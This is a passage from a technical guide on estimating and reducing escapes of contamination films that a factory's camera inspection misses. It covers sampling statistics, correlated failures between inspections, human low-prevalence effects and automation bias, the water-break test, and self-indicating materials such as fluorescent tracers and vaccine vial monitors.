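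An assessor can calculate how likely the factory was to notice a given rate of escapes. Veterinary authorities do a similar calculation for infections, which Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. The authorities choose a "design prevalence", the level of infection they want to rule out, and calculate how likely their surveillance would have been to find it. If the true rate were 100 escapes per million, the factory, with 100,000 panels and a q of 5 per cent, would have had only a 39 per cent chance of noticing at least one. The value of q has to come from other evidence. Meletis and colleagues point out that surveillance of an uninfected population produces only true negatives and false positives, which contain no information about how well the tests detect infected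 animals.

The 3/n rule also treats the panels as independent trials, which is doubtful if most of them passed through the factory during one dry spring. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines the same doubt about software tests. As failure-free runs accumulate, an assessor with this doubt can eventually become less confident that the failure rate is low, because strongly correlated outcomes would also produce a long run of successes. This does not happen if the software may be free of faults, but that exception does not apply to a factory that has already shown that some films are masked.

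### Two inspectors with the same blind spot

Another common approach is to have two inspectors examine the same panels separately and compare their findings. Statisticians call this capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to count animals. If the first inspector finds n₁ defects, the second finds n₂, and n₁₂ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / n₁₂.

The share of the second inspector's defects that the first also found is an estimate of the fraction of all defects that the first inspector finds. If he found 90 per cent of the second inspector's defects, he presumably found 90 per cent of all defects, so dividing his count by 0.9 gives the total.

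Suppose that a batch contains 100 films, 20 of them masked, and that each inspector independently finds 90 per cent of the other 80. On average, the films divide up like this:

| | Second inspector finds it | Second inspector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First inspector finds it | 64.8 | 7.2 |
| First inspector misses it | 7.2 | 0.8 visible and 20 masked |

Each inspector finds 72 films, and on average both find the same 64.8, so the estimated total is 72 × 72 / 64.8 = 80. This correctly includes the 0.8 visible films that both missed, but it omits the 20 masked films, and it would still be 80 if there were 1,000 of them. The comparison also overstates each inspector's detection rate, which appears to be 90 per cent but is actually 72 per cent.

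The formula assumes that one list is equally likely to include an item whether or not the other list includes it. *drpop* (2021), which presents software for such estimates, states this assumption explicitly. Here the first inspector finds 90 per cent of the films that the second found, but only 26 per cent (7.2 of 28) of those that the second missed. The factory cannot calculate the second percentage, because it depends on how many films neither inspector saw. The software allows the chance to vary with recorded conditions, so the factory could analyse humid days separately, but the problem would remain because masked and visible films occur on the same humid days.

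Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, treat this as a general limit. Every estimate of the number of unobserved cases needs an assumption about how they relate to the observed ones, and the data cannot test that assumption. Models that fit the observed counts equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. They recommend giving no estimate if the analyst cannot justify an assumption from knowledge of the setting. The panel factory is in a worse position, because its own trials have shown that the usual assumption is false.

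Medical statisticians have developed a more elaborate method for judging a test when no reliable reference test exists. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, apply two tests to the same people in two populations where the disease is not equally common. In each population, the results fall into four groups: both positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement. The four shares add up to one, so each population supplies three independent figures, and together they supply six. There are also six unknowns: two rates of detection, two rates of false alarm and two disease prevalences. The equation for two positive results, as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets it out, is

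P(both positive) = Se₁Se₂p + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − p).

Here p is the prevalence, Se is a test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects the disease over all cases, and Sp is its specificity, the share of healthy subjects it correctly clears. Multiplying the two sensitivities is valid only if the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among subjects with the disease, a miss by one test does not make a miss by the other more likely. Each test must also perform equally well in both populations.

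Shared masking violates the independence assumption, but the violation can't be detected from the data. Suppose that one mould leaves films on 5 per cent of its panels and another on 10 per cent, and that a fifth of the films from each mould are masked. The method counts the panels with masked films as clean, so it estimates the film rates as 4 and 8 per cent and each inspector's sensitivity as 90 per cent. These estimates fit the data perfectly because the visible films satisfy the independence assumption.

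Even when the shared misses are only partial, the usual checks are unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They created 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of settings, fitted a model that assumed independence, and applied three standard checks. The checks indicated some kind of poor fit in 65 to 74 per cent of cases, but identified the linked pair in only 10 to 12 per cent and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 50 to 65 per cent. The model typically overestimated the sensitivities of the linked tests by about nine percentage points, and in the worst cases by about 40, while it tended to underestimate how common the disease was. Agreement between inspectors is therefore poor evidence that m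 is low unless there is a separate, physical reason to think they would miss defects on different films.

### Where evidence about the masked fraction can come from

The factory can make films deliberately, break panels that passed, or trace failures in service back to their causes. The number of panels it needs varies enormously:

| Aim | Method | Panels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Show that m is below 2% in one set of conditions | Made films, with no misses | 149 |
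| Estimate an m near 20% to within 5 percentage points | Made films | 246 |
| Estimate an m near 2% to within 1 percentage point | Made films | 753 |
| Show that masked escapes on humid days are below 200 per million | Break passed panels, with no weak bonds | about 15,000 |
| Show that masked escapes over the year are below 20 per million | Break passed panels, with no weak bonds | about 150,000 |

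The two estimates use the standard formula n = 1.96² × m(1 − m)/e², where e is the acceptable error. The other rows use the calculation behind the 3/n rule. All five assume independent panels. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* adjusts for groups of similar items by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number taken from each group and ρ measures how alike a group's members are. In its example, a survey that would need 545 independent cattle needs 1,477 when vets sample 20 from each herd and ρ is 0.09. If panels were coated and photographed in daily groups of 20 with the same ρ, the 246 made films would become 667.

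Deliberately made films are the most efficient source of evidence because every panel in the trial has a defect, so the factory doesn't have to wait for a one-in-a-thousand event. A miss doesn't prove that a film was masked, since the system overlooks some visible films too. With d at 99 per cent and no masking, the system would get through 149 films without a miss only 22 per cent of the time. The engineers can count every miss as masked, which gives a cautious upper figure for m. Alternatively, they can repeat the blind test with other models and experienced inspectors, and remove from the count any films that those models and inspectors reliably find.

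This kind of trial measures masking under chosen conditions, but the factory also needs to know how often real films occur under those conditions. If humid air masks a fifth of films, m over the year is 2 per cent only if a tenth of all films form on humid days. The humidity log shows how many panels went through on those days, but moisture may also affect how much release agent stays on a panel. If films were twice as common on humid days as on dry ones, the escape rate would rise from 29.8 to 50.6 per million, and testing with made films would not reveal the increase.

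Breaking bonded panels samples actual production, so the result does not depend on whether the films are realistic. However, masked escapes are so rare that the sample must be very large. To show that their rate is below 20 per million, the factory would have to break about 150,000 panels, three-quarters of a year's output, and find no weak bonds. If the true rate were exactly 20 per million, the factory would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting that result. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about 1.5 per million. If the pull test revealed only some weak bonds, the sample would have to be larger still.

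A more realistic programme, in which 300 panels are broken and no weak bonds are found, shows only that the escape rate is below 1 per cent, or 10,000 per million. That limit is 500 times the figure in question, so destructive sampling cannot support the claim by itself.

Sampling is more useful when the factory chooses panels that are likely to have a film, just as Meletis and colleagues recommend concentrating surveillance on the groups most likely to be infected. The factory could take panels from freshly coated moulds on humid days, when perhaps one in 20 has a film. If a fifth of those films are masked, 300 panels would include about three masked films. That is too few to estimate the masked fraction precisely, but enough to check whether natural films are masked at all.

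Failures in service are the most direct evidence of harm, and a single one traced to a film that left no trace in the stored image proves that masked escapes occur. In principle, a collection of them could even give m without anyone knowing q. If masked and visible films are equally likely to cause a failure that someone traces, then

m / (1 − m) = (1 − d) × (masked failures / visible failures).

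If d is 99 per cent, eight failures from masked films and four from visible ones would give an m of about 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 0.5 to 8 per cent. With six escapes a year and a q of 5 per cent, the factory would need about 40 years to collect those 12 failures. The method would also understate m if visible films tend to be thicker and fail sooner.

Counting the failures directly is no better, because the count depends on how many people report them. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies not to use the rate of spontaneous reports to classify how often a side effect occurs.

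The factory should at least record each failure in detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs that don't specify whether a software failure was a false alarm or a missed danger can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. A complaint file that records only "panel separated" has a similar defect, because it counts masked films, overlooked films and badly mixed glue together. Salako and Muhammad also assume that investigators have classified each case correctly, so the factory would have to allow separately for classification errors.

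### Reporting a masked fraction that rests on judgement

For most factories, m will combine a measured part with an estimated one. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* separates mild uncertainty, where there is enough information for a precise judgement, from severe uncertainty, where only a partial or imprecise one is possible. Uncertainty about the masked fraction is usually severe, so the engineers should report a range and show how they obtained it.

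Suppose the engineers estimate from trials with specially made films, allowing for how well these resemble real ones, that the masked share in humid air is between 10 and 25 per cent, with a best estimate of 20 per cent. They judge from humidity logs and mould records that between 5 and 20 per cent of films form in humid air, most likely 10 per cent. Multiplying the low ends gives an m of 0.5 per cent, the best estimates give 2 per cent, and the high ends give 5 per cent. With p and d unchanged, the escape rate is between 15 and 60 per million, with a best estimate of about 30.

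The top of this range is not a 95 per cent limit, even if the upper limit of each input is. If the two errors are unrelated, the chance that both inputs exceed their upper limits is only 0.25 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several 3/n limits this way compounds the pessimism beyond the stated 5 per cent and can distort comparisons between options. An engineer who uses the worst case for one remedy and the best estimate for another may choose the wrong one. The safety case should therefore describe the 60 per million as a worst case within the stated ranges and use the same assumptions for every option.

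A Bayesian analysis still requires judgement. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst believed before seeing the data, and with little data the prior largely determines the result. If a trial of 30 made films found none masked, a prior that treats every value of m as equally likely would give an average m of 3.1 per cent, while Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice meant to be neutral, would give 1.6 per cent. The corresponding escape rates are 41 and 26 per million. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, therefore advise analysts to be "candid" rather than "conservative", by using the information they have and presenting the whole resulting distribution.

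The assessor also needs to know how large m can be before the claim fails. If E is the highest acceptable escape rate, rearranging the formula gives

highest acceptable m = [E/p − (1 − d)] / d.

A claim of at most 50 escapes per million fails if m, the share of films that are masked, exceeds 4.0 per cent. The assessor then only has to decide whether the evidence rules out a higher share, which is easier than agreeing on a single value. The factory's entry might read: "We estimate that 2 per cent of films are masked and judge that the true figure is between 0.5 and 5 per cent. The masked share in humid air comes from trials, but the share of films that form in humid air is our judgement. The claim of at most 50 escapes per million fails if m exceeds 4.0 per cent." Like the record of the masking tests, the entry needs a name and a review date.

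This entry does not support the claim, because the range extends to 5 per cent. The factory could accept a higher limit or try to narrow the range. If better evidence showed that at most 15 per cent of films form in humid air, the upper end would fall to 3.75 per cent and the claim would hold throughout the range. A better vision model would help much less, because with d at 99.9 per cent and m at 5 per cent, the escape rate would still be 51 per million.

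## Setting up an independent inspection

The factory can inspect panels a second time before gluing them, but this helps only if the second inspection finds films that the camera misses. The second inspection is independent if it misses films for different reasons than the camera does. A good candidate for detecting release agent is the water-break test, in which a worker runs clean water over a panel and watches it drain. Water covers a clean, wettable surface in an unbroken sheet but beads where a film repels it.

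The test is too slow to replace the camera, and each tested panel has to dry before gluing, but a worker can do it beside the line. If the test detects the humid-day films, then a practical method exists, and the factory should correct its record to say that the films are masked only from the camera and the other sensors it tried.

### The chance that both inspections miss

For a particular defect, let θ₁ be the probability that the first inspection misses it and θ₂ the probability that the second does. If nothing else links the two results, both miss that defect with probability θ₁θ₂. Averaging over all defects gives

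P(both miss) = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

E[θ₁] and E[θ₂] are the ordinary miss rates. The covariance is positive when defects that are hard for one inspection to detect tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose two inspectors each miss 10 per cent of defects. If the covariance between their misses is zero, 1 per cent of defects are missed by both. Now suppose that 5 per cent of defects are invisible to both inspectors. These make up half of each inspector's misses, so each also misses 5.26 per cent of the visible defects. If those remaining misses are independent, both inspectors miss 0.28 per cent of the visible defects and all of the invisible ones, or 5.3 per cent of all defects. A third inspector with the same miss rate and blind spot would reduce that only to 5.0 per cent.

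The result comes from software engineering, where separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions will not fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same way, so θ₁ and θ₂ are equal and the covariance is the variance of the difficulty, which cannot be negative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that even teams that never talk to each other fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

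Littlewood and Miller showed that two deliberately different inspection methods can miss fewer defects together than two methods that fail independently. If half the films are thin, and one method misses a fifth of the thin films and no thick ones while the other misses a fifth of the thick films and no thin ones, each misses 10 per cent of the films but no film escapes both. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, when the covariance between the two methods' chances of missing a film is not negative, the worst case is Eckhardt and Lee's, in which both inspections are of the same kind, so repeating an inspection is the least useful way to spend the money.

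Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that assessors cannot assume failures are independent, so they need evidence of how often failures coincide. If two inspections each miss 10 per cent of faults, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which proves the equivalent limits for groups of AI agents, shows that the individual miss rates alone cannot narrow this range.

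### What the second inspection must not share with the first

The most important difference is the physical principle. The camera depends on reflected light, whereas the water-break test depends on how water wets the surface. For the same reason, de-icers' hands found ice that their eyes missed.

Different access or timing can also help if the cause of the masking is local or temporary. A panel left overnight in a dry room might show a film that was invisible in humid air, although it might also collect dust. The second inspector should be a different person with different incentives, because someone whose bonus depends on the number of panels shipped has a reason to pass doubtful ones. The second inspector should also decide without seeing the first verdict.

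The cheapest second inspections share too much with the first:

| Second inspection | What it shares with the first | Likely result for a masked film |
|---|---|---|
| Another model trained on the same labels | The image and the labelling errors | Misses it |
| A person viewing the stored image | The image | Misses it |
| A second camera of the same type | Reflected light and humid air | Usually misses it |
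| A person looking at the panel | Reflected light and humid air, but the person can tilt the panel | May find it |
| A blind water-break test | Very little, if the film repels water | Should find it |

A second model from a different supplier would still receive the same image, and the two models may also share weaknesses. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote many versions of the same program. At least two versions failed together on 429 test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Versions that failed on the same inputs included some written by different agents and in different programming languages. Inspection models may behave differently, but a factory that claims its two models are independent should have to show that they don't tend to fail together.

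### How often people miss what they can see

A person doing the second inspection will also miss some visible defects. The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes a trial in which twelve working inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on ten tasks, mostly on a Boeing 737 kept for such trials. One task used panels with 117 cracks that were visible beyond the rivet heads. Each inspector found between 22 and 77 of them.

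Eleven of the twelve inspectors reached 90 per cent detection at crack lengths between 4 and 9 mm, and the twelfth reached it at 23 mm. In an earlier experiment on the same panels, a typical eddy-current inspection, which senses how a crack disturbs electric currents in the metal, reached 90 per cent at about 2.5 mm. The comparison is slightly unfair to the inspectors, because many of the cracks in the trial were smaller than those airlines rely on finding by eye.

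The researchers used video recordings to separate failures to notice a mark from failures to judge it correctly. Inspectors noticed only 44 to 69 per cent of the marks that cracks had left, but two of them correctly judged every mark they noticed. Beads of water should make noticing easier. The factory still has to measure each inspector's detection rate on this task, because inspectors who did well on the crack panels did not reliably do well on a similar task inside the aircraft.

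Rare defects are even harder to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Many later experiments with letters, luggage and mammograms have found the same pattern.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably either. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and the researchers could use fewer than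 half of the eligible results.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, based on 60 people who searched for targets at 10 or 50 per cent prevalence. Breaks and shorter shifts should help if inspectors miss films because their minds wander, but inspectors who have become too reluctant to report a film need a reason to expect one.

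At the factory, about six contaminated panels out of 200,000 get past the camera each year. If four workers shared the job of testing every panel, each would see a real film once or twice a year. Experiments rarely use a prevalence below 1 per cent, so nobody knows how well people would detect films this rare, but there is little reason to expect them to do well.

One way to help inspectors catch rare defects is to insert known ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, raised detection in the ordinary trials, whether the extra trials came in one burst or were spread throughout the session.

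Becker and colleagues found false alarms in at most about 2 per cent of trials, with no significant increase from the extra ones. Wolfe's group had earlier tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that those bursts also raised false alarms. The factory should therefore count both misses and false alarms.

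The inserted defects have to resemble the real ones. In a second experiment, people searched for a T or an O, and the more often a letter appeared in the added trials, the better they became at detecting it. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked more at shapes similar to the inserted targets, not because they examined more items. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards.

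It seems sensible to tell inspectors how they did on the inserted films, but not to confirm every clean panel. Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to people expecting more targets, and Caruso and colleagues found a stronger bias towards answering "absent" when people learned the result of every trial. When targets are rare, most of those results only confirm that nothing was there.

### Checking what someone else has already decided

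Adding a second person does not always help. Wolfe's group found no benefit from having two people search together, while other studies of double reading found that it reduced misses of rare targets. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested double reading by having sixty people search 320 simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise. One image in ten contained the letter. Some people worked alone, and others believed they were working in a pair in which neither partner could see the other's marks.

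People working alone found 39.8 per cent of the targets, and the pairs found 70.9 per cent. The members of the pairs individually found about 50 and 46 per cent, so together they would have found about 73 per cent if their misses had been independent. Their misses may therefore have overlapped slightly more than expected by chance. The pairs still found more than the 64 per cent or so expected from two independent solo workers, because their members each found more than people working alone did. Several participants found each target, so none was masked, and the good result for pairs does not carry over to defects that neither inspector can see.

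In a second experiment, second inspectors saw marks from a supposed partner who was nearly always right. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. When the marks stopped in the last quarter of the session, second inspectors found 3.1 of nine targets and first inspectors found 4.0, a difference small enough to be chance. Cymek saw no clear advantage for blinding across the two experiments, but in an earlier study where people did several tasks at once, second inspectors checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's results.

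The evidence for blinding is stronger when the first inspector is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot marked nearly 95 per cent of the defects but missed five near the end. Students working alone missed 16 per cent of those five on average (finding 4.2), and students checking after the robot missed 34 per cent (finding 3.3). Both groups had uncovered almost all of each board, which suggests that the second group looked at the defects without paying enough attention.

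Wrong advice can do more damage than incomplete advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, a far higher error rate than would be acceptable in a factory.

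The drop was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where people interpreting X-ray images answered before they saw the AI's advice and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. The tasks were too different to compare these results directly with those of Dratsch's radiologists. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which found a steep loss of accuracy after wrong advice in face matching, also cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces reliance on wrong advice.

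Other findings point the other way. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies. In one, physicians were more accurate when the advice came after their own diagnosis. In the other, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, because they rarely revised a decision once they had made it. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a benefit from AI that explains its verdicts, based on experiments that included factory workers inspecting real product images.

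These studies mostly measure whether AI advice improves the final decision, and it often does, because the advice is usually right. But the camera wrongly passes every masked film. The factory should therefore give more weight to what people do after wrong advice, even if seeing the camera's verdict would improve their average accuracy.

Workers who only operate the camera station should not count as a second inspection. In a pilot at a factory making kitchen-appliance panels, *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) recorded an 82 per cent drop in how often operators looked at the part after an AI system took over much of the checking. Inspection time fell from 82 to 61 seconds per unit. The pilot met its aim of saving time, but a safety case could no longer rely on operators to notice what the system missed.

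### Setting up the water-break test

The factory should first check that the test works on its panels. Some plastics repel water even when clean, and panels made of them would all fail. The test also cannot find contaminants that water wets easily. The engineers should glue some panels that have been through the test and dried, then pull them apart to see whether the water itself weakens the bond.

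Next, they should measure how often the test finds films that the camera misses. Its average detection rate can be badly misleading. On the factory's earlier figures, the camera alone lets 29.8 contaminated panels per million through. The effect of a second inspection on every panel would be:

| Second inspection | Visible films detected | Masked films detected | Escapes per million |
|---|---|---|---|
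| Second camera with the same blind spot | 99% | 0% | 20.1 |
| Water-break test, weak on masked films | 99% | 50% | 10.1 |
| Water-break test, equally good on both | 95% | 95% | 1.5 |

The weak water-break test detects 98 per cent of all films, more than the test that is equally good on films the camera catches and films it misses. Multiplying its overall miss rate by the camera's would predict 0.6 escapes per million, but the true figure is 10.1. The camera and the water-break test could easily miss the same films in practice, because a film thin enough to disappear from the image might also be too thin to break the water sheet.

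The engineers therefore need a trial on masked films. They can coat panels, photograph them in humid air and keep the ones that the model passes. If the water-break test then finds the film on all of 59 such panels, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the test detects at least 95 per cent of similar films. With a fifth of films masked in humid air, they would have to coat about 300 panels to get 59 that the model passes. They should also include clean panels to measure false alarms.

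Hiding the camera's screen does not blind the inspectors if only passed panels reach the water station, because they then know the camera has passed every panel they see. The factory should send the rejected panels through the same station in random order, which adds about 17 to a day's production of 800. Over the year, about one in 22 of the rejected panels would have a real film, so including them also makes films a little less rare for the inspector. Each inspector should record a verdict under their own name before anyone reveals the camera's. Cymek suggests individual accountability and feedback as ways to keep up effort.

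The factory could also insert two coated panels per hundred, varying the thickness and position of the film and using only films that the camera passes. These panels should look like normal production and carry serial numbers that the inspector cannot interpret. A supervisor has to account for every one before gluing starts, or some could end up in the product. If the factory inserted 400 of these panels over a year and inspectors found 380, it could estimate the detection rate at 95 per cent, give or take about two percentage points.

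### Testing every panel or only some

Testing 800 panels a day at two minutes each would take about 27 hours of work, or four people. The factory may prefer a sample, but a sample does not protect the panels left out. If the water-break test detects 95 per cent of both visible and masked films, the choices for a year's production are:

| Panels tested | Tests a year | Films found a year | Contaminated panels glued a year |
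|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| A random 5% | 10,000 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| A random 20% | 40,000 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Every panel on humid days | 20,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Every panel | 200,000 | 5.7 | 0.3 |

Testing the 5 per cent sample would normally find no escapes. Ten thousand tests with no escapes found would show only that the escape rate is below about 320 per million. That limit is roughly ten times the true rate, so the sample is also a weak way to estimate it.

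If the masking occurs only on humid days, testing every panel on those days works much better than testing a 20 per cent sample and takes half the work. It also introduces a new common cause of failure, because a faulty humidity gauge would leave the camera without a backup when one was needed. The factory should use two gauges of different types and require the test if either shows humid air.

The inspection should also test some panels on dry days, in case something other than humidity hides films. A 5 per cent sample would mean 9,000 tests a year, and finding no films in them would put the dry-day escape rate below about 350 per million. The engineers expect 10 per million, so the tests would reveal a large underestimate but not a moderate one.

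Testing a sample can protect the untested panels if the factory holds the whole batch until the result is known. This works best when films occur in clusters, for example because one mould received too much release agent. If ten panels in a batch of 100 have films, testing five at random gives about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one panel has a film, the chance is about 5 per cent.

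### What a disagreement triggers

The factory needs to decide in advance what to do when the camera and the water-break test disagree, because a supervisor with a late order will be tempted to trust whichever one passed the panel. A simple rule is to glue only panels that pass both.

If water beads on a panel that the camera passed, the factory should set the panel aside and hold every panel made in the same mould since the last clean result. Workers should not keep retesting the panel until it passes, since the first wash may have removed or spread the film. A laboratory can analyse the surface instead. If it confirms release agent, workers should test all the held panels and clean the mould. The engineers should then repeat the blind test on the stored image to decide whether the camera's model needs better training or the panel counts towards the masked fraction.

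Most of these alarms will be false. If the water-break test wrongly rejects 1 per cent of clean panels, it will produce about 196 false alarms on the year's humid days, compared with four real films. Inspectors who see many false alarms may start to ignore alarms altogether. The laboratory has to answer quickly, and the factory should track the number of false alarms as closely as the number of inserted films that inspectors miss.

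When the camera rejects a panel but the water forms an unbroken sheet, the camera has most likely raised a false alarm. It may also have detected a contaminant that water wets, so the panel should stay out of production until someone has cleaned it and it has passed both inspections.

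## Using materials that reveal their own defects

The water-break test finds masked films by adding a step to the line. The factory could instead change the release agent so that a film shows up in the photograph. This would make the agent a self-indicating material, which is a material or marking that changes visibly, or in another easily sensed way, when the defect is present.

For a masked film, the distance V between the image distributions of clean and contaminated panels is zero, but a change to the panel can raise it. Suppose a dye in the release agent makes 90 per cent of the masked films glow, and clean panels never glow. Then 90 per cent of these contaminated panels produce images that no clean panel produces, so V rises to 0.9. A model that has learned to recognise the glow could catch up to 90 per cent of the films without rejecting any clean panels.

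### How the indicators work

A fluorescent tracer is a dye that absorbs light of one colour and emits light of another. The supplier mixes it into the release agent. The factory adds an ultraviolet lamp and a filter that keeps the lamp's reflected light out of the camera, so a clean panel looks dark and a film of release agent glows. The method may well work in humid air because it doesn't depend on how the surface reflects light, but the engineers still have to test that.

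The glow gets weaker as the film gets thinner. A film of thickness L containing dye at concentration c absorbs a fraction 1 − 10^(−εcL) of the lamp's light, where ε measures how strongly the dye absorbs. For a very thin film this is about 2.3εcL, so halving the thickness halves the glow. The masked films are probably the thin ones, so the dye concentration has to be high enough for the thinnest film that matters to stand out from the panel's own faint glow. Adding more dye only helps up to a point, because crowded dye molecules suppress one another's emission.

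The dye also has to stay with the release agent. If the dye soaks into the panel or evaporates, a harmful film of the agent can remain dark. If the dye spreads without the agent, clean panels will glow.

Dyes can also show missing coverage. If the factory used a primer that stuck only to clean panels, it could dye the primer and reject any panel with a dark patch. If the lamp failed or the supplier forgot the dye, every panel would fail and the line would stop. This is an advantage over putting a tracer in the release agent, where the same faults would mean that nothing glowed and the masked films passed as before.

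A dye marks only the substance that contains it. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Small Airline Continues to Win Big Battle Against Aircraft Ground Icing* (1992) describes how Finnair's crews used red de-icing fluid, which let them see where they had sprayed. Ice may still remain under the fluid. In 1985 a Finnair mechanic and a pilot confirmed that there was fluid on the wing of a DC-9, but it covered a solid sheet of clear ice, which broke loose during the take-off run and damaged both engines.

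To reveal impact damage, manufacturers can mix microscopic capsules of dye into a coating. Carbonless copy paper works in a similar way, with the pressure of a pen breaking capsules on the back of the top sheet and marking the sheet below. On a composite part, a hard blow breaks the capsules and leaves a coloured spot, even if the surface has sprung back and the damage is all inside. The size of the capsules and the thickness of their shells determine how hard the blow must be. Engineers have to match that to the blow that damages the part, or the coating will miss damage or mark harmless knocks.

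A surgical sponge soaked in blood looks much like the tissue around it, and plain gauze barely shows on an X-ray. Manufacturers therefore add a thread containing barium sulphate, which absorbs X-rays strongly and appears as a bright line. The thread doesn't make the sponge easier to see by eye, so it helps only if someone X-rays the right part of the body and recognises the line, which may be crumpled or lie in front of bone.

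### Labels that record heat

Heat can ruin a vaccine without changing its appearance. According to *Vaccine cold chain and understanding what underpins vaccine security*, cold-chain failures and partly used vials compromise an estimated 25 per cent or more of doses. A single large temperature deviation can spoil thousands of doses, sometimes without staff knowing.

The vaccine vial monitor is a sticker with a heat-sensitive square inside a darker ring. The square darkens permanently, and faster at higher temperatures. A health worker discards the vial once the square is as dark as the ring. Because the reference colour is printed beside the square, the comparison still works in poor light, which would also help a camera.

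Manufacturers choose among several versions to suit the vaccine. The number in each name is roughly the life of the label in days at 37°C, so VVM2 lasts two days and VVM14 lasts fourteen. At 20°C, as *Using long-range freeze-preventive vaccine carriers in Nepal* reports, VVM2 lasts 18 days, VVM7 lasts 78 and VVM14 lasts 156. To estimate how much of the life a journey has used, divide the time spent at each temperature by the label's life at that temperature and add the results:

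share of life used = t₁/T₁ + t₂/T₂ + …

A VVM7 vial that spends 39 days at 20°C has used half its life, and another three and a half days at 37°C would use the rest. The Nepal study applied the VVM2 equation as a worst case to vaccines in insulated carriers. The typical loss was 0.25 per cent of the vaccine's life and the largest was below 1 per cent. These figures are good evidence about the carriers, but they come from an equation, so they don't test how well people or cameras read the stickers.

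The label measures exposure to heat, which is only a proxy for the condition of the vaccine. *The effect of cool water pack preparation on vaccine vial temperatures* describes vial monitors as well validated below 37°C, but cites a study in which the monitors did not track the loss of potency at higher temperatures. They also do not respond to freezing, which ruins some vaccines. A safety case could therefore claim that a vial has stayed within its heat allowance, but would need other evidence to claim that the vaccine works. *Controlled temperature chain for vaccination in low- and middle-income countries*, a review of programmes that allow vaccines out of the refrigerator for a limited time, nevertheless found ten studies that relied on vial monitors as the only indicator of the vaccine's integrity. Five programmes used indicators that react to a peak temperature instead of accumulated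 heat.

People also have to look at the label and understand it. At 8 of 16 health facilities in Uganda, staff preparing for outreach sessions did not check it, and most of the health workers interviewed did not know how to (*Gaps in vaccine management practices during vaccination outreach sessions in rural settings*). In a district of Ghana, all 21 staff interviewed had heard of the label, but only 13 could state its purpose and 8 could explain how it works (*Effective Vaccine Management*). Results were better in Morogoro, Tanzania, where 82 per cent of vaccinators named safety and quality monitoring as its main function (*Vaccine management practices among healthcare workers in Morogoro, Tanzania*), though that figure does not show how many could read the label correctly during a working day.

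If staff check only half the vials, they will catch only about half the spoiled ones, even with a perfect label. A camera could check every vial if its model had learned to compare the square with the ring.

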